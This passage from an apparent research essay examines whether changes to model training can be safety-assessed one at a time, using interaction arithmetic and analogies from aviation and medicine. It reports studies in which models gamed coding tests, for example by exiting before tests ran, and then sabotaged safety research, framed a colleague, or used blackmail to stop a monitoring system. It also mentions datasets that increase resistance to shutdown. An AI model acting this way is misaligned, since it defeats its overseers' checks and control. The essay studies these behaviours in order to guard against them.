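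They attribute this to growing sensitivity. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, it did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Their simplest mathematical model shows why this can eventually outweigh the benefit of learning more. Pretraining learns features of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which costs $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ for noise of size $\gamma$ in a model of width $d$. The net change in loss after adding noise is

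$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = \sigma\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)$$

Learning strong features lowers the disturbed model's loss, but once the feature strength $\sigma$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, each further feature raises it. For example, if $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06.

Springer and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one with random noise when they fine-tuned small models at a fixed learning rate. Higher rates caused more damage and made the decline start earlier. Lower rates could delay it, but the models sometimes learned the new task less well. The effect of longer pretraining therefore depends on the fine-tuning settings. It may also depend on model size, since Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

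*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) argues that lowering the learning rate during pretraining, as developers normally do, makes the model more sensitive to later changes. This could confound comparisons between checkpoints of one run, because each has a different learning rate. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with small models by lowering the rate to zero in every run, and longer pretraining still made the models more fragile.

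In experiments with 60-million-parameter models, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) delayed the decline with an optimizer that favors parameter values whose neighbors also have low loss. A higher peak learning rate also reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, even when it began to worsen the base model's loss. Choosing the learning rate by pretraining loss alone would have missed this benefit.

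### What reinforcement learning can build on

Whether reinforcement learning works can depend on a small share of the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial math problems. The same calculation could appear in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included problems of 2 to 20 arithmetic operations in one context but only two-operation problems in the other, and the share of these two-operation problems varied.

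Every model then went through reinforcement learning on the same mix of problems from both contexts. The models learned to solve the rare context's harder problems, even those with 20 operations, when that context had made up 1% of pretraining, but not when it had made up 0% or 0.1%. At 1%, the share of problems they solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 60 percentage points.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the pretraining problems fixed at 2 to 10 operations and varied the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered, extended its abilities most reliably. Easier problems mostly made it more consistent at what it could already do. The best data for reinforcement learning therefore depends on the pretraining data, and a developer who changes the pretraining data might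 also need to change the reinforcement learning data.

If unwanted skills follow the same pattern, raising a topic's share from 0.1% to 1% could have little effect on the base model but a large effect on the model after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and the 1% threshold may be specific to their small models and artificial problems.

### The best checkpoint may not be the best start

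The checkpoint with the highest score before reinforcement learning may not produce the best final model. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, checkpoint A always solves 60 and never solves the other 40, while checkpoint B solves each problem half of the time. A has the higher accuracy, 60% versus 50%. But if each model makes 16 attempts per problem, B will almost certainly solve every problem at least once, whereas A will never receive a reward on the 40 it can't solve. Reinforcement learning that starts from B can therefore learn from many more of the problems.

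Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, found such a reversal in a 124-million-parameter model. They compared two ways to use the same corpus of worked solutions to reasoning puzzles. Staged training used the solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning. "Unified" training mixed them into the late pretraining data and sometimes also used them during reinforcement learning. On the main set of puzzles, the staged model was more accurate than any unified model before reinforcement learning, but the best unified models overtook it afterward.

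That comparison changes both the starting checkpoint and the later training, so the checkpoint may not explain the whole difference. In a second experiment, Song and colleagues trained 760-million-parameter models on math by either the staged or the unified method, then gave all of them identical reinforcement learning on programming, so only the starting checkpoint differed. The unified models started with lower programming accuracy but finished with higher accuracy on both tests.

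The timing of data mattered even when its average share stayed the same. Song and colleagues mixed general text into reinforcement learning on math at an average share of 0.5%, either spreading it evenly or stopping halfway through training. Stopping halfway gave better programming accuracy, but the final model predicted the general text less well. Comparing training only with and without this text would not have revealed the tradeoff.

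*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites work by Kang and colleagues in which fine-tuned checkpoints with higher accuracy sometimes led to weaker models after identical reinforcement learning. The share of problems a checkpoint solved at least once in many attempts was a better predictor of the final model's performance. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, some checkpoints could do each step of a task reliably, but reinforcement learning didn't improve them because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on combined steps made large gains possible.

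These findings are not a reason to prefer weak checkpoints. In the simplified setting that Patel and colleagues studied, longer supervised fine-tuning led to both faster learning and better final performance. Accuracy before reinforcement learning is useful evidence, but it can't replace training the candidates through that stage.

### Random rewards that improve some models

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's test scores even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in math, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review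 of this research.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the limit described earlier on how far training can push a token's probability. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, so without clipping the pushes would cancel out on average. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through the effect of a 20% limit.

| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
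|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

If the first token's probability rises above 0.60, clipping blocks further upward pushes but lets downward ones through. If it falls below 0.40, clipping blocks downward pushes and lets upward ones through. The two limits balance, so the token tends to stay near 0.50. The second token can never reach its upper limit, because a probability can't exceed 1. Only its lower limit has any effect, so on average clipping pushes the token upward. Random rewards can therefore raise the probability of whatever the model was already likely to write.

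Training with uninformative rewards only helps if the model's existing habits are good. According to Shao and colleagues, the important habit is reasoning in computer code. Qwen does this often, and its answers are more often correct when it does. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90% when the model was trained with such rewards.

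Wu and colleagues argue that the model was mostly recalling answers it had seen in pretraining. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favors likely tokens, but think it strengthens memorized answers on MATH-500 instead of a general habit of using code.

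They also trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach math in general. It is weaker evidence that contamination explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because the new test also used a different kind of problem and a different reward, which gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

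A standard chat template lowered the Qwen model's score before reinforcement learning, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the score back to its level without the template. A developer who measured the starting model with the template would overestimate what reinforcement learning had added.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, that strong models benefit from random rewards even without contamination. Proponents of this explanation calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also treats the role of clipping as unresolved.

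Under all three explanations, the effect of the reward depends on earlier training. An engineer who tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could mistake a faulty reward for a useful one, because even random rewards raise that model's score. Testing the reward on a second model with different pretraining would help expose the mistake.

### Documents, exploitable tasks and the training prompt

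The most safety-relevant evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before the tests run so that none fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks, taken from the company's own training environments, that allowed such cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research.

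Prior knowledge, the tasks and the training prompt all affected the outcome. The models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents earlier in training or from hints in the prompt, and the tasks then rewarded them for using the hacks. When the prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned. This method, called inoculation prompting, presumably works because a model that has permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as a bad actor.

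In March 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The table shows the average misalignment rate across the paper's tests for individual runs that learned to hack.

| Source of knowledge about the hacks | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
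| Prompt only | 4.0% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Documents only | 12.8%, 10.0% | 6.3%, 5.7% | Didn't learn to hack |
| Documents and prompt | 10.1%, 14.8% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Neither | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

For Olmo 7B, the runs with documents had much higher rates than the run with only a prompt, while for Olmo 32B the source made little difference. The high averages for Olmo 7B come mainly from one test, in which the model framed a colleague for a violation in up to 71% of trials. The Olmo runs with documents also started from an earlier checkpoint and had a different course of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents. Calculating the interaction between documents and prompt requires the last row. The researchers ran the two together only because of a configuration error.

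Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned when it could hack than when it couldn't. The increase for Olmo 7B was less certain, because the model without hacks also became more misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that the documents alone didn't increase misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues found that they did in two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning.

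Jose and Stastny came closer to a full factorial experiment. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, with or without these documents, on coding tasks that either allowed hacks or had the flaws patched. The prompt always included hints about the hacks. For the tasks that allowed hacks, they also tried prompts that permitted hacking. Higher scores in the table mean more misalignment.

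| Tasks | Prompt | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | No permission to hack | 0.25 to 0.36 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Exploitable | Permission to hack | About as low as with patched tasks | Lower than without permission |
| Patched | No permission to hack | Lower than with exploitable tasks | Lower than with exploitable tasks |
| Patched | Permission to hack | Not reported | Not reported |

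The documents were supposed to protect the model, as the prompt did, but they made the outcome worse. The ranges in the first row don't overlap, although each covers only four or five runs. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more willing to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Leaving out the blackmail test made the initial difference much smaller, but the model with documents still ended up significantly more misaligned. This suggests that the documents and the hacking reinforced each other.

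Permission to hack prevented broader misalignment when it was in the prompt, but giving it in documents earlier in training failed to prevent misalignment and apparently made it worse. Tests before reinforcement learning wouldn't have revealed this. The model trained on the documents spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view under pressure, and approved of its own hacked answers, which all suggested that the intervention had worked. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it.

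The benefit of giving permission in the prompt may depend on the model or the settings. Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings with Olmo 7B, with one run each. On two of their tests, they saw the most misalignment with prompts meant to prevent it. They also penalized the model for moving away from the original model, which may have affected the result.

Jose and Stastny's clearest evidence of an interaction comes from a control experiment with a less worrying trait. They trained the model on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Then they measured how often the model gave consequentialist reasons in moral dilemmas.

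| Training | Consequentialist answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline rate |
| Documents only | No substantial increase |
| Reward hacking only | No substantial increase |
| Documents, then reward hacking | Substantial increase |

The experiment tested all four combinations of the documents and reinforcement learning, and the model's behavior shifted only when it had both. The documents had taught the model something about reward hackers, which began to affect its own answers once it became one. The experiment used a single model and one set of coding tasks, and the documents were designed to link reward hacking to the shift in behavior. But a reviewer who tested each change without the other would have approved both.

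## When is it sound to assess each change separately?

Assessing training changes separately is sound when there are few of them, testers know each one's effect precisely, and there is good reason to expect little interaction. A typical model update probably doesn't meet these conditions.

### The argument in full

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One way to build it for an updated model is change-by-change assurance, which clears a set of changes by showing that each one alone is acceptable. Suppose again that the baseline gives bad replies 4% of the time and the limit is 7%, which leaves a safety margin of 3 percentage points. Written out in full, the argument is:

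1. Each change alone raises the rate by no more than its tolerance.
2. The tolerances add up to less than the safety margin.
3. Interactions add no more than the part of the margin that the tolerances leave over.
4. The baseline has not moved since the team tested the changes and calculated the margin.
5. The measurements cover the hazards that matter.
6. Therefore, the model with all the changes is safe enough to release.

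The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but a list of changes that each passed a test supports only premise 1. Premise 2 is simple arithmetic, but the limits it sets can be hard to test. If 20 changes share the 3 points equally, each may add only 0.15 points. Reliably detecting a rise from 4% to 4.15% takes about 270,000 replies per model, according to the earlier formula for small effects.

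### Twenty results of "no detectable effect"

As the earlier example showed, finding no detectable effect from each of twenty changes doesn't establish that their total effect is small. To see how much such tests could miss, suppose testers collect 500 replies from the baseline and 500 from a model with one change, and both show a rate of 4%. The observed difference is zero, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

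If all 20 tests give this result, the margin of error on the total is about 11 points, well above the 3 points available. This margin comes from adding the variances of the errors. If $v$ is the sampling variance of one measured rate, each difference has a variance of $2v$ and the sum of 20 differences has a variance of $40v$. Adding up the upper limits instead would allow a total of nearly 49 points, which is far too pessimistic because chance is unlikely to hide a large increase in every test.

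This calculation assumes a fresh sample from the baseline for every test. If testers reuse one baseline sample, its error enters all 20 differences. A sample that happened to show a rate 1 point too high would make every change look 1 point better than it is, an error of 20 points in the total. The variance becomes

$$20v + 20^2v = 420v$$

and the margin of error rises to about 35 points. Measuring the baseline with 10,000 replies would bring it back to 11. By comparison, 500 replies from a single model with all 20 changes would measure that model's rate to within about 2 points if it were still near 4%, and the result would include any interactions. Seed noise would add to the uncertainty in every case.

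### How small effects can reach 29 points

The joint effect of a set of changes is exactly the sum of their standalone effects, their pairwise interactions and higher terms:

$$Y_{\text{all}} - Y_{\text{baseline}} = \sum_i e_i + \sum_{i<j} I_{ij} + \sum_{i<j<k} I_{ijk} + \cdots$$

Here $e_i$ is the standalone effect of change $i$, and $I_{ij}$ is the interaction between changes $i$ and $j$, as defined earlier for A and B. The three-way term $I_{ijk}$ is the joint effect of changes $i$, $j$ and $k$ minus their standalone effects and pairwise interactions. Later terms are defined the same way for larger groups. With 20 changes there are 20 standalone effects, 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and just over a million terms in all.

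The table shows the largest possible total when each standalone effect is at most 0.5 points, each pairwise interaction is at most 0.1 points, and all higher-order interactions are zero.

| Changes | Standalone effects | Pairs | Pairwise interactions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 points | 6 | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 10 | 1 point | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 45 | 4.5 points | 9.5 points |
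| 20 | 10 points | 190 | 19 points | 29 points |

Under these bounds, four changes together are certain to stay within the 3-point margin, but five might not. With 20 changes, the pairwise interactions could contribute nearly twice as much as the standalone effects, even though each interaction is at most a fifth of the size. Interactions among three or more changes could also matter. If every group of three added 0.02 points, the total would rise by another 22.8 points.

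The worst case requires every term to push the rate up. If the terms have independent random signs, with 0.5 and 0.1 points as their standard deviations, they mostly cancel out and the typical total is much smaller:

$$\sqrt{20 \times 0.5^2 + 190 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{6.9} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

Even then, the total would exceed the 3-point margin about 13% of the time if it follows a roughly normal distribution.

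Assuming random signs may also be too optimistic. Developers often choose changes because they improve the same scores, such as user approval. If flattery raises those scores, the chosen changes will tend to increase flattery. This is an inference, and the GPT-4o update is only suggestive evidence for it, because OpenAI never published the separate effects. But even a slight shared tendency would matter, since its combined effect grows with every added change, while random effects partly cancel. If the standalone effects of 20 changes averaged 0.2 points upward and their 190 pairwise interactions averaged 0.02, the expected total would be 4 + 3.8 = 7.8 points.

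Interactions may be less likely than standalone effects to share the same sign. In the five-change experiment on small language models, every change lowered the loss on its own, but some of the six clear interactions were positive and others negative. Their absolute values add up to 0.111 nats, but their signed sum is only −0.017.

The limit of 0.1 points per pair is an assumption, but the research and privacy examples described earlier had an interaction of at least 26 points. Testing could hardly establish the limit, because a single pair would take about 12,500 training runs with the seed noise assumed earlier. Premise 3 therefore has to rest mostly on knowledge of how the changes can affect each other.

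### How other engineers reason by parts

Safety engineers justify assessing a system's parts separately by restricting how the parts can affect each other. This is difficult even for aircraft, which regulators certify as a whole. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) explains why with the example of Concorde's tires. In normal operation, the tires affect the rest of the aircraft through their contact with the runway and the heat they give off after the wheels retract. But a disintegrating tire can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. Engineers couldn't discover that hazard by studying the tires alone, and it might not exist on another aircraft.

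Rushby concludes that separate certification isn't feasible in general but could work for aircraft software under strict conditions. One condition is partitioning, where the shared computer system stops a faulty program from corrupting another program's memory or blocking its communications. Engineers can then use assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, they show that the thrust reverser is safe if the engine controller behaves in certain ways, and separately show that the controller does behave that way.

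These assumptions must cover failures too, so the thrust reverser needs a safe response to missing or corrupt engine data. A failure in one component also mustn't cause a worse failure in another. The approach becomes impractical if components depend on each other in strong or complex ways. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* adds that components must have no way to interact outside their known interfaces, even if some of them are faulty or malicious. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* identifies shared resources as one source of unintended interfaces.

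Telephone companies had a similar problem when they added services such as call forwarding and voicemail. Software engineers call this problem feature interaction. A 2013 textbook, quoted by Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) in *WIFI*, defines it as behavior that is hard to deduce from the individual features.

*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a case in which Bob emails Alice anonymously through a forwarding service. When Bob goes on vacation, his automatic reply goes straight to Alice and reveals who he is. Both features work as intended, and only their combination harms him. Zave stresses that other interactions are helpful, so engineers can't forbid them all.

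*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) applies the idea to systems built from several machine learning models. One example is an image-captioning system in which one model detects objects, another writes candidate sentences, and a third picks the best sentence. The system captioned one photo as a teddy bear on top of a computer, although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the list of detected objects, the caption got worse, because it described the glasses in the picture as worn by a person who wasn't there.

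Kästner and colleagues contrast this with software that calculates taxes. A specification determines the correct output of each component, so if every component is correct, the whole calculation should be too. Fixing one component may expose a fault that already existed in another. A learned model has no such specification. Engineers know only how often it is right on a test set, which doesn't determine how well it will work with other models. Kästner and colleagues add that imperfect divisions of a system into components usually work well enough in practice, but engineers still need to test the whole system.

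### Does training have interfaces?

Training a single model offers no obvious equivalent of partitioning, because every change can affect the same weights, even when one engineer edits the fine-tuning data and another adjusts the optimizer. In Rushby's terms, the weights are a shared resource with nothing to prevent its users from interfering with one another. No one can list everything that a checkpoint carries from one training stage to the next, although it may resemble an interface. For example, the documents about reward hacking seemed to have had the intended effect before reinforcement learning.

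Assume-guarantee reasoning is easier to adapt. A reviewer could approve a dataset on the condition that weight decay stays above a stated value and that training starts from a particular checkpoint. An engineer who later wanted to lower weight decay below that value would have to reopen the approval. This would help with known dependencies, such as those among learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but not with dependencies that nobody had written down. It would also be weaker than Rushby's version, because the reviewer would have test results instead of a guarantee.

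Developers can isolate changes better by using separate models. Kästner and colleagues point out that the models in a larger system usually exchange only limited messages and can't alter each other's internal state. This lets engineers decide in advance how to resolve conflicts, for example by making a self-driving car follow the lowest speed that any component outputs. Retraining one model leaves the other models' parameters unchanged, though it can still change their inputs, as in the captioning system.

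Some changes within one model are nearly independent even without a barrier. Bordt and Pawelczyk found this for data on unrelated subjects, which supports premise 3 for similar changes. But they measured particular datasets, whereas partitioning would also protect against combinations that nobody has tried.

### When the baseline moves

A safety case can become invalid after engineers finish it. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, warn that a change that seems harmless may undermine a distant part of the argument. The case can also become invalid without any change to the system. For example, a railway's safety case may assume that drivers respond to a warning alarm, but drivers who hear it too often may learn to cancel it without thinking.

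Kelly and McDermid's method records claims, evidence and assumptions in a diagram that shows which depend on which. When something changes, engineers mark everything that depends on it as possibly damaged, then decide what to repair. Their example is a nuclear reactor control system that must respond within 5 seconds. Code analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. If engineers later find a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests still support the claim with time to spare. Kelly and McDermid compare such a safety margin to a car's crumple zone, because it absorbs the damage before the rest of the argument is affected.

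The method would be harder to use for training. It traces only recorded dependencies, and it is designed to flag too much rather than too little. Carlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed methods of this kind and found that they flag more of a safety case than a change affects, and that there were few attempts to quantify the impact. Because a training change can alter any of a model's parameters, a cautious reviewer might have to flag nearly every earlier test result.

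Researchers have started to address this problem for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that each retraining or data update can invalidate existing evidence and proposes claims that compare a new version with the previous one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes earlier work on safety cases for AI alignment for leaving out maintenance over a system's lifetime.

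Comparing each version only with the previous one allows the gradual drift described earlier. Medical researchers call this drift bio-creep. It can occur over a series of non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than a set margin.

In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) estimated how well the margins in 174 trials protect against accepting worse treatments. They simulated each trial 10,000 times, assuming that 69% of new treatments are truly worse than the old ones. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse. The estimate depends on that assumption and counts even tiny losses, but passing such a trial is poor evidence that a treatment is no worse at all. The same applies to a training change that passes because it stays within its tolerance.

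A fixed reference helps prevent this drift. For antibiotic trials, *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends comparing every new drug with the same high-quality treatment. The US FDA recommends something similar for medical devices that use AI. Under its 2024 guidance, manufacturers can get a set of planned modifications approved in advance, and their tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version.

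The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess each modification individually, discuss how one affects another, and describe their cumulative impact. The guidance isn't binding, but assessing each change separately wouldn't be enough to meet it.

### Side effects that reviewers don't foresee

Premise 5, that the measurements cover the hazards, was false for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Reviewers could try to spot untested hazards by reading each change. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) reported how well machine learning researchers could do this with fine-tuning data.

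Automated searches produced 6,575 small datasets, each of which makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many of the datasets look ordinary. For example, one contains answers to everyday questions, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. In the study, 21 researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. The table compares their accuracy with that of a frontier AI model.

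| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior that the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior that the search targeted | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Random guesses are right half the time on the first measure because many datasets cause several of the behaviors. About 67% of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, so a participant who always gave that answer would have beaten the average researcher. This also raised the frontier model's score, because the model usually chose resistance to shutdown when it missed the targeted behavior. Its 57% on the stricter measure is therefore better evidence that it could read the data more accurately than people could.

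The researchers would probably do better on ordinary training data, because the searches favored surprising datasets. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the model again. But 72% of the datasets also affected all five of the other models they tried, so most of the effects weren't specific to one model.

Reading a change therefore gives only weak evidence about its side effects, even when it is the only change. Ye and colleagues tested the datasets one at a time, and predicting the combined effect of several would presumably be harder.

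### Doesn't the final test settle it?

Developers test the finished model before release. For any behavior that these tests measure precisely, it doesn't matter whether change-by-change assurance is sound. The finished model's rate of that behavior already includes every standalone effect and every interaction, so a reviewer can compare it directly with the limit and ignore premises 1 to 4.

Premise 5 still matters because the final tests can catch only the problems they measure, as the GPT-4o update showed. In its account of that failure, OpenAI said it had used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, and conceded that "our evals won't catch everything".

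Rare failures are difficult to rule out even with the right test. If a model doesn't fail in 500 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

Testers can also search for changes they didn't anticipate. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, argue that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to this. Their system compares two models' free-form answers, proposes descriptions of how they differ, and checks each description on new answers. To test it, they instructed one of two otherwise identical models to adopt a persona, and the system identified the persona in all four runs for each of 36 personas. Developers could use it to compare the baseline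 and the finished model, although it can find only differences that appear in answers to the prompts it tries.

Testing each change separately doesn't catch problems that the final tests miss if both sets of tests measure the same behaviors. Reviewing each change is still useful for deciding what else to measure. A reviewer who learns that an update rewards the model for thumbs-up ratings has a reason to test the finished model for flattery, even if the new reward passed every test by itself.

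## What evidence could cover the combined effect?

The easiest way to get evidence about a combined effect is to test the combined model, which developers have to train anyway. Other methods mainly help to explain a bad result or catch problems that this test misses. The comparison below uses an invented set of 20 changes, again with 4% bad replies at baseline and a limit of 7%.

| Changes | Effect of each alone | Joint effect |
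|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | +4 points |
| 3 and 4 | +1 point | +1 point |
| 5 to 14 | +0.1 points | +1 point |
| 15 to 20 | None | None |

The separate effects add up to 3 points, which would put the rate at the limit. The actual rate with all 20 changes is 10%, mostly because changes 1 and 2 are harmful together.

The next table applies when the developer has already trained the baseline and one model for each change alone. It lists only the extra training needed, with one run per model. Merging a change means adding it to the shared pipeline.

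| Evidence | Extra training | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the combined model | None | Total effect on each measured behavior | The cause, unmeasured behaviors, rare failures |
| Test after each merge | 18 runs | The merge at which the rate jumps | Earlier changes that the jump depends on |
| Leave-one-out tests at release | 20 runs | Each change's effect with the other 19 present | Changes with overlapping effects |
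| Tests of selected pairs | 1 run per pair | Interactions within those pairs | Other pairs and larger groups |
| Short dependence test from a checkpoint | About 4% of a run | Datasets that quickly affect each other's results | Slow effects, most changes to code and settings |
| Allowance for interactions | None | Nothing | Interactions larger than the allowance |
| Comparison with a fixed older model | None | Drift over several releases | Which release or change caused it |

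### Applying the options to the 20 changes

With 1,000 replies from the combined model, testers would measure its 10% rate to within about 2 percentage points. That measurement would be enough to block the release but wouldn't show which changes to remove.

Testing after each merge gives a hint but can mislead. If engineers merge the changes in numerical order, the rate stays at 4% after change 1 and rises to 8% after change 2. They would reject change 2 and finish at 6%. If they merged in the reverse order, they would blame change 1 instead.

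In leave-one-out tests, removing either change 1 or change 2 would lower the rate from 10% to 6%. Since neither had any effect alone, engineers could infer that both interact with something. But removing just change 3 or just change 4 would make no difference, so engineers would miss their shared effect. These tests also take a lot of compute. Each one in ScaleRL took 16,000 GPU-hours, so 20 of that size would take 320,000.

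The dependence test that Bordt and Pawelczyk developed takes far less compute. For 20 datasets, it would need 4,100 training steps, compared with 100,000 for their full training run. The total is made up of 21 continuations of 100 steps each and 2,000 steps to estimate the noise. However, if each dataset replaces about 1% of the text, the continuation with all of them replaces 20%. That is well above the 5% at which Bordt and Pawelczyk began to see slightly worse general predictions, so the test itself might create interference.

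An allowance is the part of the safety margin that reviewers reserve for interactions. Setting a separate limit on each pair's interaction gives a figure too large to be useful, like the 29-point worst case calculated earlier. The developer's past releases are a better guide. For each one, engineers can subtract the sum of the changes' separate effects from the measured joint effect. If they have ten such gaps and the next release is like the others, there is a 1 in 11 chance its gap will be the largest yet. In the invented set, the gap is 3 points, as large as the entire margin, so any allowance that left some of the margin for the changes' separate effects would have been too small.

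Finally, suppose a model from a year ago gave bad replies 2% of the time. If engineers drop change 2, the new model's rate is 6%, 2 points above the baseline but 4 points above the older model. Testers should retest the older model on the current prompts with the current grader, because its original score may have come from an easier test.

### Choosing which pairs to test

Changes are more likely to interact if they act on the same part of training. Reviewers can record what each change affects and then list the pairs that affect the same thing, as in this example.

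| What the changes share | Example | Changes in the set | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A thumbs-up signal and a signal that favors long replies | 4 | 6 |
| Data domain | Advice about research data and advice about personal data | 5 | 10 |
| Optimizer quantity | Learning rate and weight decay | 3 | 3 |
| Adjacent stages | Documents about reward hacking and a new reward | 2 sets of documents, the same 4 rewards | 8 |

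This gives 27 pairs to test out of 190. Each criterion follows from a mechanism described earlier. If 27 runs are too many, reviewers can start with the pairs that could affect the most serious hazards.

The list can't be complete, because it contains only the kinds of connection that reviewers already know about. For example, a faster inference engine and a lower learning rate share none of the four properties, yet Hugging Face's experiments suggest that such a pair can stop a model from learning. Reviewers could now add a fifth property, but only because researchers have studied the problem. Before the SmolLM3 team found its bug, few reviewers would have thought to pair the random seed with the number of GPUs per model. The list also leaves out interactions that need three or more changes.

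A cheap way to look beyond the list is to split the changes into two bundles of ten and train a model with each. Together with the baseline and the combined model, these give the four rates needed to calculate an interaction. If one bundle contains the odd-numbered changes and the other the even-numbered ones, each has a rate of 5.5%, so

$$I = 10 - 5.5 - 5.5 + 4 = 3 \text{ points}$$

This covers all 100 pairs with one change from each bundle, as well as larger groups that span both. It measures only their net effect, which here is +3 points (+4 from changes 1 and 2, and −1 from changes 3 and 4). If changes 1 and 2 were in the same bundle, that bundle would exceed the limit by itself, so engineers would still learn something.

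Seed noise means this takes more compute than it sounds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, as assumed earlier, the standard error of $I$ is 2 points with one run per model. Four runs per model would reduce the standard error to 1 point.

### Searching for differences automatically

Most of these methods measure behaviors that someone chose in advance. The automated comparison that Pope and colleagues published in May 2026 is designed to find unexpected ones. It groups prompts by subject and collects free-form answers from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ.

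A second language model then checks the description on answers to other prompts from the same group. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other, without being shown which model wrote it. The method keeps a description only if these scores separate the models significantly. Among the descriptions kept, a statistical correction limits the expected share of false ones to 5%.

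In the persona experiment described earlier, the descriptions came from prompts about other personas, but an average of 65% of the prompt groups still revealed the right persona. This suggests that the method can detect a broad shift without prompts written to expose it. But an explicit instruction to adopt a persona probably changes a model's answers more than most minor training changes do.

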